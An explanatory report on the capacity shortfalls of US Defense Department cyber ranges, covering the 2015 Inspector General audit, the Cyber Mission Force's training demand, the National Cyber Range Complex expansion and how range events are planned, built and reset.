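# Capacity Shortfalls of US Defense Cyber Ranges and the Persistent Cyber Training Environment

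## Cyber ranges and who uses them

A cyber range is a closed set of computers, networks and staff on which people can practice or test cyber attack and defense without endangering the networks they depend on. The US Defense Department runs several, where its cyber units train and rehearse missions and the offices that buy weapons and software test how new systems hold up under attack. From the mid-2010s on, the department's auditors and testers reported that the ranges could not serve everyone who needed them and did not resemble real networks closely enough. The main remedy for training was the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, an online platform that the Army began in 2016 for US Cyber Command, which directs the military's cyber operations.

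### Why not use the real network

In a conference briefing, the staff of the National Cyber Range (2017), a Defense Department range in Orlando, Florida, gave five reasons not to test attacks on real networks. A test may harm the target system, or other systems and people connected to it. It may interrupt military operations. On an open network, an attack can show an observer which weakness the attacker exploited and with what tool. A live network also seldom contains a realistic adversary at the scale a tester wants, and experimenters cannot hold it constant while they change one variable at a time. The Orlando staff were then working on a copy of the data links inside an aircraft, because some tests should not be run on a real aircraft, especially in flight.

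Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for its 2019 audit, *DOD Training*, that cyber teams could count real operations toward part of their training. But teams cannot rerun a real operation, and they make any beginner's mistakes in front of an adversary.

### Capability, capacity and three colors

The usual definition of a cyber range comes from a working group under the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that oversees test ranges. *DoD Cyber Range Capabilities Not Fully Developed to Meet Increasing Demand* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2015) adopts it, defining a range as the "designated set of capabilities" that produces the environment a cyberspace exercise needs. The chairman of the body that coordinated the ranges instead wanted wording from a May 2015 Pentagon memorandum, which described range infrastructure that supports testing, training,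 exercises, experimentation, mission rehearsal and research. The auditors refused because the memorandum listed the uses of ranges without defining one. They were right about that, but the chairman's wording included testing. The auditors' definition mentions only exercises, although a good part of their audit concerns tests of new equipment.

A *capability*, in the working group's terms, is a service, technique or asset that meets a specific need. For a range, this means what it can reproduce, such as a warship's network or a busy part of the internet. *Capacity* is how much of this the range can do at once or in a year. The distinction matters because more hours on a range can ease a shortage of capacity but do not help a crew whose ship the range cannot imitate. An *event* is one scheduled use of a range, such as an exercise, a team's certification or a system test, and the *range environment*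 is the imitation network that staff build for it. *National Cyber Range*, the Test Resource Management Center's overview of the Orlando range, gives a limit of four independent tests at a time. The range's staff counted 58 events scheduled or executed in fiscal 2016.

Range staff label the parts of an environment by color. Blue is the friendly side, which the Inspector General took to mean the Defense Department's own network and US critical infrastructure. Red is the potential adversary's network. Gray is the internet in between, with its websites and ordinary traffic.

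A small case makes this easier to picture. For Cyber Fortress 25, an exercise that the Virginia National Guard described, organizers built a virtual copy of the networks of a typical electric cooperative, covering both its office computers and the systems that run its physical equipment. Defenders worked in eight separate enclaves. A red team, meaning specialists with permission to attack as an adversary would, used the methods of a known state-sponsored group, and a "white cell" wrote the scenario, built the range and controlled the play. The cooperative's networks are the blue environment here. A fuller version would add a red environment, with the servers from which the attackers operate, and a gray one, where customers pay their bills and employees read the news. Without that gray traffic the attack is nearly the only thing moving on the wire, and spotting it is too easy. (A red team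 is a group of people and a red environment is a network. An American red team may well work from a red environment.)

### The four ranges of 2014

In March 2014 the Department of Defense finished the charter of the DoD Enterprise Cyber Range Environment, a joint body to coordinate four very different cyber ranges. The department sponsored other ranges, but chose these four to provide a unified, DoD-wide service.

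According to the Inspector General, the main function of the Joint Information Operations Range in Norfolk, Virginia, was to provide a secure, accredited, closed network over which people at distant sites could join the same event. Its apparent forerunner, the Information Operations Range, belonged to US Joint Forces Command, also in Norfolk. AFCEA, a military communications association, described that earlier range as a place to try out deception, electronic warfare and psychological operations as well as operations on computer networks. The network remained in use after the 2014 arrangement ended. According to Norket (2021), in *NPS Gains Access to Joint Information Operations Range*, it had more than 100 access points in the United States and abroad when the Naval Postgraduate School joined it, and it connected the school to both the Orlando range's successor and the Persistent Cyber Training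 Environment. A lecturer there explained that the school cannot imitate a Navy ship's systems on an unclassified network, but it can use the range to connect to an organization that already has identical ones.

The DoD Cyber Security Range is a standing copy of the department's network. It began operating in 2009 in Stafford, Virginia, according to *Cyber Workforce Development*, a Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) web page. DISA sponsored the range, the Marine Corps ran it, and it was free to users. It provided simulated Defense Department and internet enclaves, generated traffic, injected threats, and imitations of DISA's data centers and internet access points. Range staff would also import a user's network on request. The range's history after the mid-2010s is hard to trace in public documents.

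Staff at the National Cyber Range build each environment to the customer's specification and wipe the equipment afterwards, so an event can use live malware. The research agency DARPA developed the range between 2009 and 2012 and then handed it to the Test Resource Management Center. The range's staff date the handover to October 2012, the first month of fiscal 2013, but the Inspector General put it in fiscal 2012. According to the center, the range could imitate a network of up to 40,000 nodes and handle work up to the highest levels of classification. The range has since grown, and the center's *National Cyber Range Complex* describes several facilities, joined by a distributed network, that serve testing, workforce training and mission rehearsal.

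The last of the four, the Command, Control, Communications, and Computers Assessments Division in Suffolk, Virginia, was hardly a range, since cyber training was a sideline to its main work. It worked for the Joint Staff, the headquarters staff that supports the Joint Chiefs. *Joint Systems Integration*, a Joint Staff budget document, describes its job as checking whether the systems of the services, defense agencies and allies worked together, and it kept a permanent copy of command-and-control systems to do this. The Joint Staff's budget plan for fiscal 2016, *Joint C5 Capability Development, Integration, and Interoperability Assessments* (2015), set targets of at least fifteen interoperability assessments a year, compared with four individual or team training events and two cyber assessments. The division had no part in the six joint cyber exercises that the Inspector General's auditors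 reviewed from fiscal 2012 through 2014, because Cyber Command did not ask for its systems until fiscal 2015.

Suffolk became more important to training than the division had been. In fiscal 2015 Cyber Command and the Joint Staff installed a more capable training platform at the Joint Staff's facility there, which teams reached over the Norfolk network. The joint range body's chairman called it the initial version of a persistent training environment and added that it did not belong to the four ranges. Cyber Command still holds exercises in the city. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM Hosts Cyber Flag 25-2* (2025) describes a month-long event there with more than 20 partner nations. The budget line that absorbed the division's money appears in the Joint Staff's *Budget Estimates FY 2027*, which is weak evidence that the division's work continues but does not show whether the division still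 exists under that name.

### The Cyber Mission Force

The largest organized group of trainees is the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out Cyber Command's operations. The command ordered the force's creation in March 2013. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the plan called for 6,187 people in 133 teams of five types.

| Type of team | Teams | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Protection | 68 | Defend the department's priority networks and systems |
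| Combat Mission | 27 | Provide offensive cyber operations for military commanders |
| Combat Support | 17 | Supply analysts, linguists and other specialists to Combat Mission Teams |
| National Mission | 13 | Defend the country against cyberattacks of significant consequence |
| National Support | 8 | Supply the same kinds of specialists to National Mission Teams |

Just over half the teams are defensive, so much of what the force needs from a range is a realistic friendly (blue) network with an enemy inside it. Offensive teams need a realistic enemy (red) network to attack.

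The force has grown since. The Army added a second wave of 21 protection teams from its Reserve and National Guard, and the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) reports that the department received authority in 2022 to add up to 14 more teams. Most of those were in place, according to a Cyber Command spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *12 of 14 new cyber mission force teams now established*. Even so, Cyber Command's chief told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that the force met readiness standards but was too small for the threat.

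A team member's training has four phases. In phase one, each service trains its own recruits in a military specialty, which may not involve cyber; a future team member may be learning a language, for example. Phase two, foundational training, is a sequence of courses for a particular job on a team. GAO found that intelligence analysts from every service had to take the same 14 courses. Cyber Command managed this phase until the services began to take it over in October 2018. In phase three, collective training, the team works together and earns its certification, normally in a joint exercise such as Cyber Flag, Cyber Guard or Cyber Knight. Certification leads to full operational capability, the official judgment that a team can perform its mission as designed. In phase four, sustainment, the team stays in practice and recertifies.

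Teams need ranges most in phases three and four, so the interval between certifications strongly affects how much range time they need. The two audit offices reported different intervals. The Inspector General, using a 2014 Cyber Command document, described a joint exercise for every team every year. GAO later found a manual that required recertification every two years, or whenever a team had lost half its people, with a yearly evaluation needed only for the best readiness rating. A two-year cycle needs half as many certification slots as a yearly one.

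Besides training on ranges, the force's teams rehearse specific missions there and test their own cyber tools before using them.

### The acquisition community

The second large group of users is the acquisition community, the Pentagon's term for the offices that develop and buy equipment and the testers who examine it. Developmental tests take place while engineers can still change the design, and those run on a range are vulnerability assessments. Operational tests come later, to determine whether the system works under realistic conditions. For these, testers use ranges to check connections, run pilot tests and reduce the risk of the main trial. The DoD Office of Inspector General also counted in this category cyber assessments of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces by region or function. In these assessments, a command has to show that it can carry out its critical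 missions while its networks are under attack.

Staff of the National Cyber Range complained that many programs used to put off verifying their security controls until just before the first operational test, when a design flaw costs most to fix. They called the result "technical debt". The Defense Department responded by moving testing earlier, which also increased the amount of testing.

Testers need a range to provide an accurate copy of one system and conditions they can repeat and measure. Teams in training can use a less exact copy, but they need an opponent who reacts and the ability to restart quickly after a failure. When both groups request the same staff and machines in the same month, someone has to decide which request takes priority.

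### Who audits what

Three offices supply most of the independent evidence on the ranges, and each looks at a different part of the subject.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether tests of major systems are adequate. It reports every year under a federal statute, most recently in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and must also comment on the facilities and money available for testing, including ranges. In the chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources*, it asked for more investment in representative target networks and emulated opponents. DOT&E is also a customer of the ranges, so it has its own interest in improving them. The Inspector General's case that demand was rising drew partly on DOT&E's plans for assessing combatant commands.

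GAO addresses cyber ranges indirectly. Its 2019 audit concerned the training and readiness of the Cyber Mission Force. *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) counted about 500 organizations with roles in military cyber operations and looked for overlap among them. GAO's findings bear on training, governance, metrics and the limits of testing, but it does not appear to have published an audit of how much range time the department has and how much it needs. The two GAO reports that the Inspector General listed as prior coverage in 2015 were, judging by their titles, about the department's cyber activities in general and its guidance to the services.

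The Inspector General's audit is therefore the only direct public examination of range capacity. It ran from April 2014 to August 2015, covered the four ranges, and concluded that they were not ready for the expected demand. The auditors interviewed officials and read plans, agreements and after-action reports. They used no computer-processed data, so their conclusion rests on people's expectations and written records, not on measured use of the machines. The report was classified Secret, and the copy that the department released under the Freedom of Information Act omits some material, including the figures for projected test demand. As a result, outsiders can check the argument about training much more easily than the argument about testing.

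## Demand for range time and the capacity to meet it

The Inspector General's auditors examined whether the Defense Department had built enough range capability to meet demand for cyber exercises. They reviewed network agreements and after-action reports from six large exercises held from fiscal 2012 through 2014, three Cyber Flag and three Cyber Guard, to see what each of the four ranges had contributed. For future exercises, they relied on planning papers and on interviews at the ranges, at Cyber Command and its parent headquarters at the time, at the Army's and Navy's cyber commands, and in the Pentagon offices for policy, purchasing and testing. They found that the ranges had supplied what Cyber Command asked for in the past exercises. The shortage they reported in December 2015 was almost entirely a forecast, so the finding depends on how accurate that forecast was.

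### Where the figure of 133 came from

Each of the 133 Cyber Mission Force teams had to complete a joint exercise to earn its first certification and then, under Cyber Command's 2014 training model, another one every year. Based on this requirement, the Joint Staff's training directorate forecast in a September 2014 issue paper about the Norfolk network that joint cyber exercises would rise to a steady 133 a year in fiscal 2017, which it called a 71 percent increase in training requirements from fiscal 2013. The DoD Office of Inspector General repeated both figures without showing how the directorate had calculated them.

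These figures are inconsistent. If 133 is a 71 percent increase, the starting figure is about 78, but nobody held 78 exercises like Cyber Flag in fiscal 2013. Even a year later, the National Cyber Range in Orlando supported one Cyber Flag and three Cyber Guards, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015), a form that explains the Pentagon's research and testing budget to Congress. Perhaps the directorate meant that 71 percent of the 133 would be new, but the starting figure would then be about 39, still roughly ten times too many.

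The directorate may have counted each team separately, so that ten teams in one Cyber Flag counted as ten. That would explain why the forecast equals the number of teams, but not the starting figure. Cyber Command only ordered the force's creation in March 2013, and 78 teams cannot have formed, trained and certified by the end of that September.

The directorate may instead have counted every training event on the Norfolk network, however small. *Joint Information Operations Range*, HigherGov's commercial summary of later budget papers, lists hundreds of mission rehearsals a year on that network. A starting figure of 78 would then be believable, but 133 would allow exactly one event per team and no others, which is an unlikely coincidence. Most likely, someone compared a count of teams with a count of events.

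Teams can share the events that a range hosts. The table gives the number of certification events that 133 teams would need each year under the yearly rule that the auditors used and under the two-year rule that GAO later found in a Cyber Command manual.

| Teams sharing each event | Recertifying every year | Recertifying every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | about 67 |
| 5 | about 27 | about 13 |
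| 10 | about 13 | about 7 |

The group sizes are assumptions, but both ends of the table are plausible. Large exercises brought many teams together, but there were also single-team events. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists a fiscal 2016 event named for the 61st National Mission Team alone. The 133 teams could therefore need anywhere from seven to 133 events a year. The Orlando range's plan for fiscal 2015 included one Cyber Knight exercise a month and two Cyber Flags. With ten teams in each, those 14 exercises would have certified the whole force every year.

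The forecast was right that demand would rise a great deal. The table counts only certification events, which are examinations, and teams also need somewhere to practice beforehand. Since a major exercise took eight to twelve months to plan, thirteen a year would have kept about eleven planning efforts running at any one time. But the figure of 133 exercises is close to useless as a measure of how much range time the force needed.

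The auditors based their finding on a fiscal 2016 deadline for all teams to reach full operational capability, but their final report noted that the department now expected this in fiscal 2018. The delay gave the ranges two more years to get through the first certifications.

### The part of the demand that is blacked out

Weapons testers supplied the other half of the forecast. The public cannot check their figures because the department removed every number from the auditors' table of projected test demand.

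Demand for range time grew as the Pentagon and Congress added requirements for cyber testing and exercises. In 2002 House appropriators directed the combatant commands and services to evaluate the security of their information systems during major exercises, and in February 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the commands to include realistic cyber conditions in those exercises. A Pentagon instruction of March 2014 called for earlier security testing. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016, Congress required cyber vulnerability assessments of major weapon systems.

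In fiscal 2017, DOT&E monitored operational tests with a cybersecurity phase for 30 acquisition programs, according to the *Cybersecurity* chapter of its annual report for that year. Not all of those tests needed a range. The Orlando range's workload is a better guide to how the two groups of users competed. In fiscal 2016, the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported, the training community used 53 percent of the range's available capacity, leaving the rest for weapons programs and other users.

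### What happened at Orlando

Officials at the National Cyber Range told the auditors that demand would exceed their capacity in fiscal 2015 and significantly exceed it in fiscal 2016. Officials at the Norfolk network also expected a shortfall. Readers can check the National Cyber Range's forecast against budget papers.

| | Fiscal 2014 | Fiscal 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Events supported | 20 | 58 |
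| Reported use of capacity | 82 percent of available capacity | 125 percent of originally provisioned capacity |
| Simultaneous events possible | 4 | 8, after an upgrade late in the year |

The range was nearing capacity before the auditors finished. The Office of the Secretary of Defense put its use at 98 percent of capacity for the second half of calendar year 2014. Two years later, the range was running 25 percent above its original capacity.

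The range held almost three times as many events in fiscal 2016 as in fiscal 2014, but its reported use rose by only about half. If both years' percentages were calculated from the same capacity, the average event in 2016 took up about half as much of the range as in 2014. The budget papers do not define capacity, so it is unclear whether events were smaller or shorter, or whether staff prepared them faster. Any of these would mean that capacity depended on how long each customer occupied the range's machines and staff, although the 2015 forecast treated it as fixed.

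The increase came even though the range's managers stopped work in the last quarter of fiscal 2016 to replace computers and prepare for a security review. Afterward, the range could run up to eight events at once and imitate a network of about 250,000 virtual machines, compared with about 50,000 in the earlier budget paper.

The budget papers count only the events held, so they don't show whether everyone got the range time they needed.

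### "No one has been turned away"

The sharpest exchange in the audit was over that gap. The chairman of the joint range body rejected the finding, writing that the ranges had met every requirement for a test, training event or mission rehearsal brought to them and that "no one has been turned away". In one of his line-by-line comments he was slightly more careful, writing that the ranges had supported all *significant* demand.

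The auditors agreed with the chairman about the ranges' past performance. Five of the six exercises they sampled had support from two or more of the ranges, and the ranges had developed what Cyber Command required for the exercises. But the auditors left their finding unchanged because its main point was about future years. They thought the chairman had conceded that point by complaining that nobody had funded the improvements his body had requested for Cyber Mission Force training.

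The best evidence against the chairman comes from Cyber Flag 15-1, an exercise just outside the sample that ran from October 27 to November 7, 2014, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's summary of its after-action report, the force's need for collective training far exceeded the number and scope of the events available. The exercise environment Cyber Command used was unstable and unreliable for both major exercises and sustained training. Staff who observed and refereed the exercise informally polled participants and found that few teams had been able to train together before they arrived.

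The poll was informal, and the auditors did not report how many teams answered. The unstable exercise environment also does not show which of the four ranges was at fault, if any was. But the observers' account deserves more weight than the figure of 133, because they were describing teams they saw directly, while most of the other evidence consists of projections by offices that were asking for money.

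The observers and the chairman could both have been right, because of how ranges received requests. For the big exercises, Cyber Command decided what to hold and when, then asked the ranges for support; teams did not book time themselves. If Cyber Command scheduled one Cyber Flag in the autumn, the ranges received one request and met it. A team with nothing to attend in the spring made no request, so its need went unrecorded. The Suffolk assessments division is an extreme case because Cyber Command requested nothing from it for the six exercises, which by the chairman's standard meant that it had fully met demand.

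Long lead times would also hide demand, because a range can truthfully report that it has refused no one if discouraged users never ask. A team that wants to practice next month has little reason to approach a range that needs most of a year to prepare a large event. A program manager who believes the range is full may test less, or test somewhere worse, and the range's managers will never hear of it.

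The ranges' own measures could not have settled the argument. In its budget papers, the Pentagon judged the Orlando range by the number of events it ran, its rate of use and the number of programs it supported, but not by the requests that users had cut down, postponed or dropped. The chairman's claim was therefore accurate but gave Congress very little information. The auditors could easily assert a need that nobody had tried to meet, but its size was hard to estimate. A log comparing the date and scale each user requested with what the user got would have helped both sides more than another forecast.

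Testers did record unmet requests for red teams, without which a free range slot is of little use to a customer who needs a realistic attack. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2016 reported that these requests were increasingly going unmet. Demand for red teams had more than doubled while private companies were hiring away experienced members, and the shortage had already delayed operational tests. A year later, DOT&E reported a growing number of scheduling conflicts and delays for the same reason. The protection teams had members who could play an opponent, but they lacked the certification and skills that the department required of a red team on its networks.

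### From one range to a complex

By the end of 2016 DOT&E agreed with the auditors that the existing ranges would not be able to fully support near-term needs for training the Cyber Mission Force, more realistic exercises and the fast-growing number of acquisition tests. It noted that the ranges had been worse off in 2011, when they were losing money to budget cuts and becoming unsustainable, and that its own proposals had helped win them more funding. It expected new investment to ease the shortage, though by less than it could have if the ranges had a single manager.

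The department split that investment between training and testing. For training, it was paying for the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, which DOT&E said took more than two-thirds of the roughly $750 million allocated to cyber ranges in the fiscal 2017 budget. For testing, it decided to replicate the cyber range in Orlando.

The February 2015 budget papers, published before the audit, already included the idea of copying the existing range in Orlando. In fiscal 2016 an internal study persuaded the department that the need was larger than it had thought. The Office of the Secretary of Defense then requested $56.1 million for fiscal 2018 under a new heading for added cyber test capacity, and planned a total of about $206 million through fiscal 2022. Cyber Mission Force teams would also be able to use the new sites. The office promised "well over four times" the capacity of the existing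 range. That would be more than 32 simultaneous events, if the office measured capacity that way and started from the eight that Orlando could then run.

In May, SAM Daily (2017) reprinted a contract notice that named five tentative range locations: Orlando, Charleston in South Carolina, Aberdeen and Patuxent River in Maryland, and Fort Walton Beach in Florida. All but Aberdeen became range sites. When the Patuxent River range opened, Southern Maryland News Net's *Navy Unveils New National Cyber Range to Bolster Defense Cybersecurity* described it as joining three others in what was now the National Cyber Range Complex.

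| Site | Main focus |
|---|---|
| Orlando | Training for the operational mission force |
| Charleston | Ships and submarines |
| Eglin Air Force Base, near Fort Walton Beach | Air Force systems |
| Patuxent River | Aircraft and their subsystems |

Other counts are higher, mostly because sources define a range differently. OODA Loop's *National Cyber Ranges*, an undated trade article from before the Charleston and Eglin sites were built, lists five working ranges and calls them "overwhelmed" by demand. Two of the five were in Lexington, Massachusetts, and at Camp Smith, Hawaii. These look like the regional nodes that the Test Resource Management Center had delivered to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and to Pacific Command. A node is a local bank of computers and range tools that spares distant users from sending everything over a long connection, but it is much less than a full copy of the Orlando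 range. The March 2026 version of an encyclopedia entry on the Test Resource Management Center's complex lists seven locations, adding Huntsville, Augusta and Oahu to the four in the table.

The new sites added capacity unevenly. Three of the four each concentrate on one service's equipment, and only Orlando focuses mainly on training, though the Charleston site also offers training and mission rehearsal, according to the military's news service DVIDS. All four use the same core architecture and tools, and the network between them lets staff and equipment elsewhere join an event, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *Test Resource Management Center National Cyber Range Complex Eglin Site*. In principle, a crowded site can therefore pass work to a quiet one. But a specialist in an aircraft's data links is harder to move than a virtual machine, so the complex probably helped weapons programs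 more than it helped teams waiting to train.

It is hard to tell whether the promised fourfold increase arrived, because a yearly count of events for the whole complex, comparable with Orlando's 58 in fiscal 2016, is difficult to find in public documents. From fiscal 2018 through 2022 the Pentagon planned to spend $420 million on the budget line that contains the complex, and HigherGov's *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC)*, another summary of budget data, shows that it spent $412 million. That line also pays for a wider test network and for data tools, so only part of the money bought range capacity. The Southern Maryland article reports that the Patuxent River site significantly expands capacity and will shorten testing, but such claims are to be expected at an opening.

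Demand kept growing. Spending on the budget line rose from $70 million in fiscal 2022 to $189 million in fiscal 2023, and the Pentagon requested $209 million for fiscal 2025. According to HigherGov, its plans then still included new government-controlled facilities to meet customer demand, nine years after it first proposed a second facility like the one in Orlando.

DOT&E's emphasis has changed over the same period. In 2016 it warned that the ranges could not take all the work, but the test resources chapter of its fiscal 2025 annual report has no such warning. This is weak evidence that the shortage of range slots is over, since the chapter lists investments and does not measure range use. For cyber operations, DOT&E asks for ranges that can generate neutral and malicious traffic and realistic scenarios. It also suggests keeping digital copies of the systems that cyber forces use, so that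 testers can work on a copy while the original stays in service. The shortage of red teams has continued despite the expansion, and DOT&E asks for more of them, along with more trained testers and cyber assessment teams, to meet rising demand for adversarial testing. It also plans to study the effects of recent cuts to the testing workforce.

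## How a range event is planned, built and reset

Events on the ranges took far longer to prepare than to run. Cyber Guard 14-1, which rehearsed the national response to a domestic cyberattack, lasted two weeks, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber Guard Exercise Tests People, Partnerships* (2014). A Cyber Command official told the Inspector General's auditors that going from planning to execution had taken ten months.

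In its *CRIS Cyber Range Lexicon*, the Cyber Range Interoperability Standards Working Group, which wrote the usual definition of a cyber range, divides an event into four stages: planning, deployment, execution and post-execution. Organizers may repeat some of them. The National Cyber Range in Orlando is a useful example of these stages because its staff described their routine in public.

### Agreeing on what to build

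An event starts with a sponsor, the organization that pays for it and sets its goals. The sponsor names a director to run it, and an architect designs the network. At Orlando, the sponsor contacts the Test Resource Management Center, which assigns a test director. The test director, the range's specialists and the customer then hold a series of technical meetings to settle the scope, decide which machines the event needs and identify anything the staff must develop specially. These meetings produce a test specification, and the range's engineers build from it.

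Planning meetings go slowly if the customer does not know what it wants to learn. Hwang and Bush (2015), in *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges*, advised planners to begin with the mission and work down to things a sensor can record. For example, if a ship's crew must keep its radar picture during an attack, planners might measure the share of time the crew has the picture, then the seconds a backup server needs to take over, and finally decide which server logs to keep. If they skip this and discover a missing measurement afterward, they have to repeat the test. Hwang and Bush also wanted planners to choose a few relevant threats because, in their experience, tests that tried to cover most known attacks on a system often ended as crude, hurried demonstrations with little data.

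Testers can use a "cyber table top", an inexpensive war game on paper, to sort threats into those they must test on a range, those that need more analysis and those they can leave alone. The staff of the National Cyber Range (2016) described how the Navy's aviation command first tested its Triton surveillance drone at Orlando and found that setting security requirements was more complicated than it had expected. The command then used a table top to plan further tests of Triton, the P-8A patrol aircraft and a related ground system.

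Large exercises need much more negotiation. Cyber Guard 14-1 brought together the National Guard, the reserves, the National Security Agency and Cyber Command to support the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The official who gave the ten-month figure said that, as in most joint exercises, planners had to work out detailed scenarios around the participants and their locations. They also needed a master scenario event list, a sequence of planned incidents that steers the exercise toward its goals. Software for building networks does little to speed up this planning.

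### Building the network

Range staff first reserve some of the range's computers as a test bed for one event. *National Cyber Range Overview* (Ferguson, Tall and Olsen, 2014) describes an internet-like environment of many virtual machines and some physical hardware, with tools for imitating traffic, scanning for weaknesses and capturing data. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, so one physical server can run many of them. Customers can bring equipment that software can't imitate well. Orlando's staff connect it as a "black box", without repeating the security accreditation for the whole range. They test wireless equipment in a Faraday cage, a shielded enclosure that blocks radio signals.

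Configuring the machines is the laborious part. Staff must install operating systems, set up routing and firewalls, start the email and web servers, create user accounts, and add the software that imitates users. Braje (2016) explained in *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges* that commercial tools for virtual networks do not help much because their makers designed them to produce identical copies of one network. A range needs a different network for nearly every event. Staff also tended to describe the network in one file for the builders and another for the traffic generator, and then lost time reconciling the two.

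Braje's group at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote a single machine-readable description that all its tools could share. A program called ALIVE reads it, builds the virtual machines, routers and firewalls, installs the software and creates the accounts in bulk. Engineers can also check the description for errors before using any range time.

Orlando had its own automated tools and a library of ready-made parts, including several versions of Microsoft's email server, webmail and shopping sites, and a working copy of the internet's naming system. Its staff claimed that automation reduced timelines "from weeks or months to hours or days". They published no measurements with the claim, which can apply only to work that can be automated. The advertised limit of 40,000 nodes is also uncertain, because the range's 2016 and 2017 briefings mentioned only "thousands" of virtual ones. A test of one aircraft's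 data links would use far fewer than 40,000.

The best account of what goes wrong is *Cyber Range Infrastructure Limitations and Needs of Tomorrow* (2018), in which Urias, Stout and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories collected observations from several years of studies. Many agencies supplied information late, which left too little time to join their networks together. On one project, organizations contributed sections of a network but did not hand over the passwords, so nobody could troubleshoot them. Field engineers typed in router settings line by line instead of pasting them. On another project, people changed the environment without logging the changes, and the range had to reload its disk images several times. At one event, everyone had to go through a single integrator for technical information.

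These are anecdotes from unnamed ranges, with no count of how often each problem occurred. But few of the failures came from a shortage of computers. The standards working group had reached a similar view in 2015, when it blamed mismatched tools for making events longer and more expensive than necessary.

### Connecting other sites and getting approval

Many events involve people or equipment elsewhere. Orlando reached them over the Norfolk network or a second network, which the Test Resource Management Center runs for testers. One reason for connecting remotely was the shortage of red teams. In *Distributed Cyber T&E* (Ferguson, 2014), an official of the center proposed having these teams attack remotely so that the department could make better use of the few it had.

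Every additional site adds paperwork. Each range or site has an authorizing official, who must accept the security risk on its behalf. These officials draw up an interconnection security agreement that records each site's equipment, level of protection and procedures. One of them settles disagreements and obtains approval from the security agencies. Someone at each site with the power to commit its people and machines must also sign a separate event agreement. One slow office can therefore delay the whole event. Responsibility is divided even within a single service. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Cyberspace Range Planning and Operations* (2022), an official at headquarters approves the security of the service's ranges, while Air Combat Command manages the scheduling system and decides who oversees connections.

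The Orlando range isolates its test beds from one another, so one customer can work with secret data while another runs a top secret event, and neither has to wait for the other to finish. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *National Cyber Range Completes Beta Phase* reported that the range could already host several activities at different classification levels during a one-year trial that ended in 2012, when Pentagon organizations ran seven large experiments on it.

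The National Cyber Range also had to renew its own approval periodically, which was one reason it paused in 2016. It reported that the pause lasted from about August 15 to October 31. At that year's pace, it would have held roughly 14 events in those eleven weeks.

### Rehearsal, execution and data

Before participants arrive, engineers run a smoke test, a quick check that the range and the systems on it work together. Hwang and Bush advised spending a week of work to save a few hours of event time. Losing three hours in an exercise with 200 participants wastes 600 hours of work, or 15 weeks of one person's time.

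A rehearsal can be a separate event. For a project called USS Secure, the Navy planned a pilot test in March 2016 to link Orlando with four Navy surface warfare centers and with Army and Navy red teams. The organizers wanted to find out whether they had enough infrastructure, what they needed to measure and what the environment lacked. They scheduled the first real assessment for September.

When the environment is ready, the range goes "hot" and the event can start. The white cell, the group that controls play, releases the planned incidents and confirms that each attack had its intended effect. Range engineers monitor the machines' health, usually over a separate control network, and often collect data over another, so that neither job disturbs play. Sensors still take up computing power and storage, so the engineers have to limit how many they use.

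Monitoring matters because a fault in the range can look like enemy action. In one exercise at Lincoln Laboratory, simulated users' successful visits to websites dropped sharply about halfway through the recorded period. Braje thought a web server might have become overloaded or someone might have misconfigured a router. A defender who saw only the failed visits could have spent time hunting for an attacker.

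At Orlando, the customer owns the data and also receives a report. Analysis often raises new questions, and the testers then start again. The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, still has developmental testers follow this order in its manual *DoWM 5000.103* (2026), from planning and execution through evaluation to a report.

### Wiping and resetting

After an event, Orlando's staff sanitize everything used in it, returning it to a known clean state with no trace of the test bed or its data. This makes live malware safe to use and lets the staff use the same machine for a top secret event and then for a secret one. Without a trusted wipe, the range would need separate computers for each classification level, and some would sit idle while others had a waiting list. The range's staff listed sanitization among the hard problems DARPA had set out to solve, along with isolation,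 automation and the imitation of complex networks.

To reset an environment, staff return it to an earlier state in the middle of an event and then continue. Engineers do this with snapshots, which are stored images of the event at a given moment. A team that loses control of its network in the first hour can then start again the same morning, and the next team can face exactly the same situation. Resetting is difficult because hundreds of machines must return to the same moment together, and a physical radar or router cannot be restored from a snapshot.

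In April 2015 the joint range body's requirements group reported that the four ranges lacked the ability to reset and restore an environment quickly during an event. They also had no common process for creating, storing and reusing environment templates. Orlando's library did not fill this second gap, because a template helps the whole department only if other ranges can find and load it. Exercise planners therefore kept paying for work that others had already done.

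### What faster preparation is worth

The auditors collected these estimates from officials:

| Event | Time to prepare |
|---|---|
| Major joint exercise | 8 to 12 months |
| Complex joint exercise | up to 18 months |
| Cyber Guard 14-1 | 10 months |
| System test, including analysis | weeks to months |

The figures come from interviews, not logs, and they measure calendar time rather than hours of work. They are good enough for a rough calculation with Little's law, a result from queueing theory. Under this law, the average number of items in progress over a long period equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends in the system.

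The Joint Staff forecast 133 exercises a year, which was probably too high. At that rate, if each exercise needs ten months of preparation, about 111 (133 × 10/12) are in preparation at any moment. If each needs one month, about 11 are. If a planning team can handle four exercises at once, the first case requires 28 teams and the second requires three. The tenfold difference in exercises under preparation remains whatever the true yearly number is.

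The 111 exercises would not each hold a test bed for ten months, since for most of that time people are only meeting and writing. An event occupies machines only while staff build, rehearse, run and wipe it. Orlando held 58 events in fiscal 2016, in about 45 weeks of operation. If its four test beds were always busy, the average event held one for about three weeks. At the 125 percent of original capacity that the range reported, the average is closer to four weeks.

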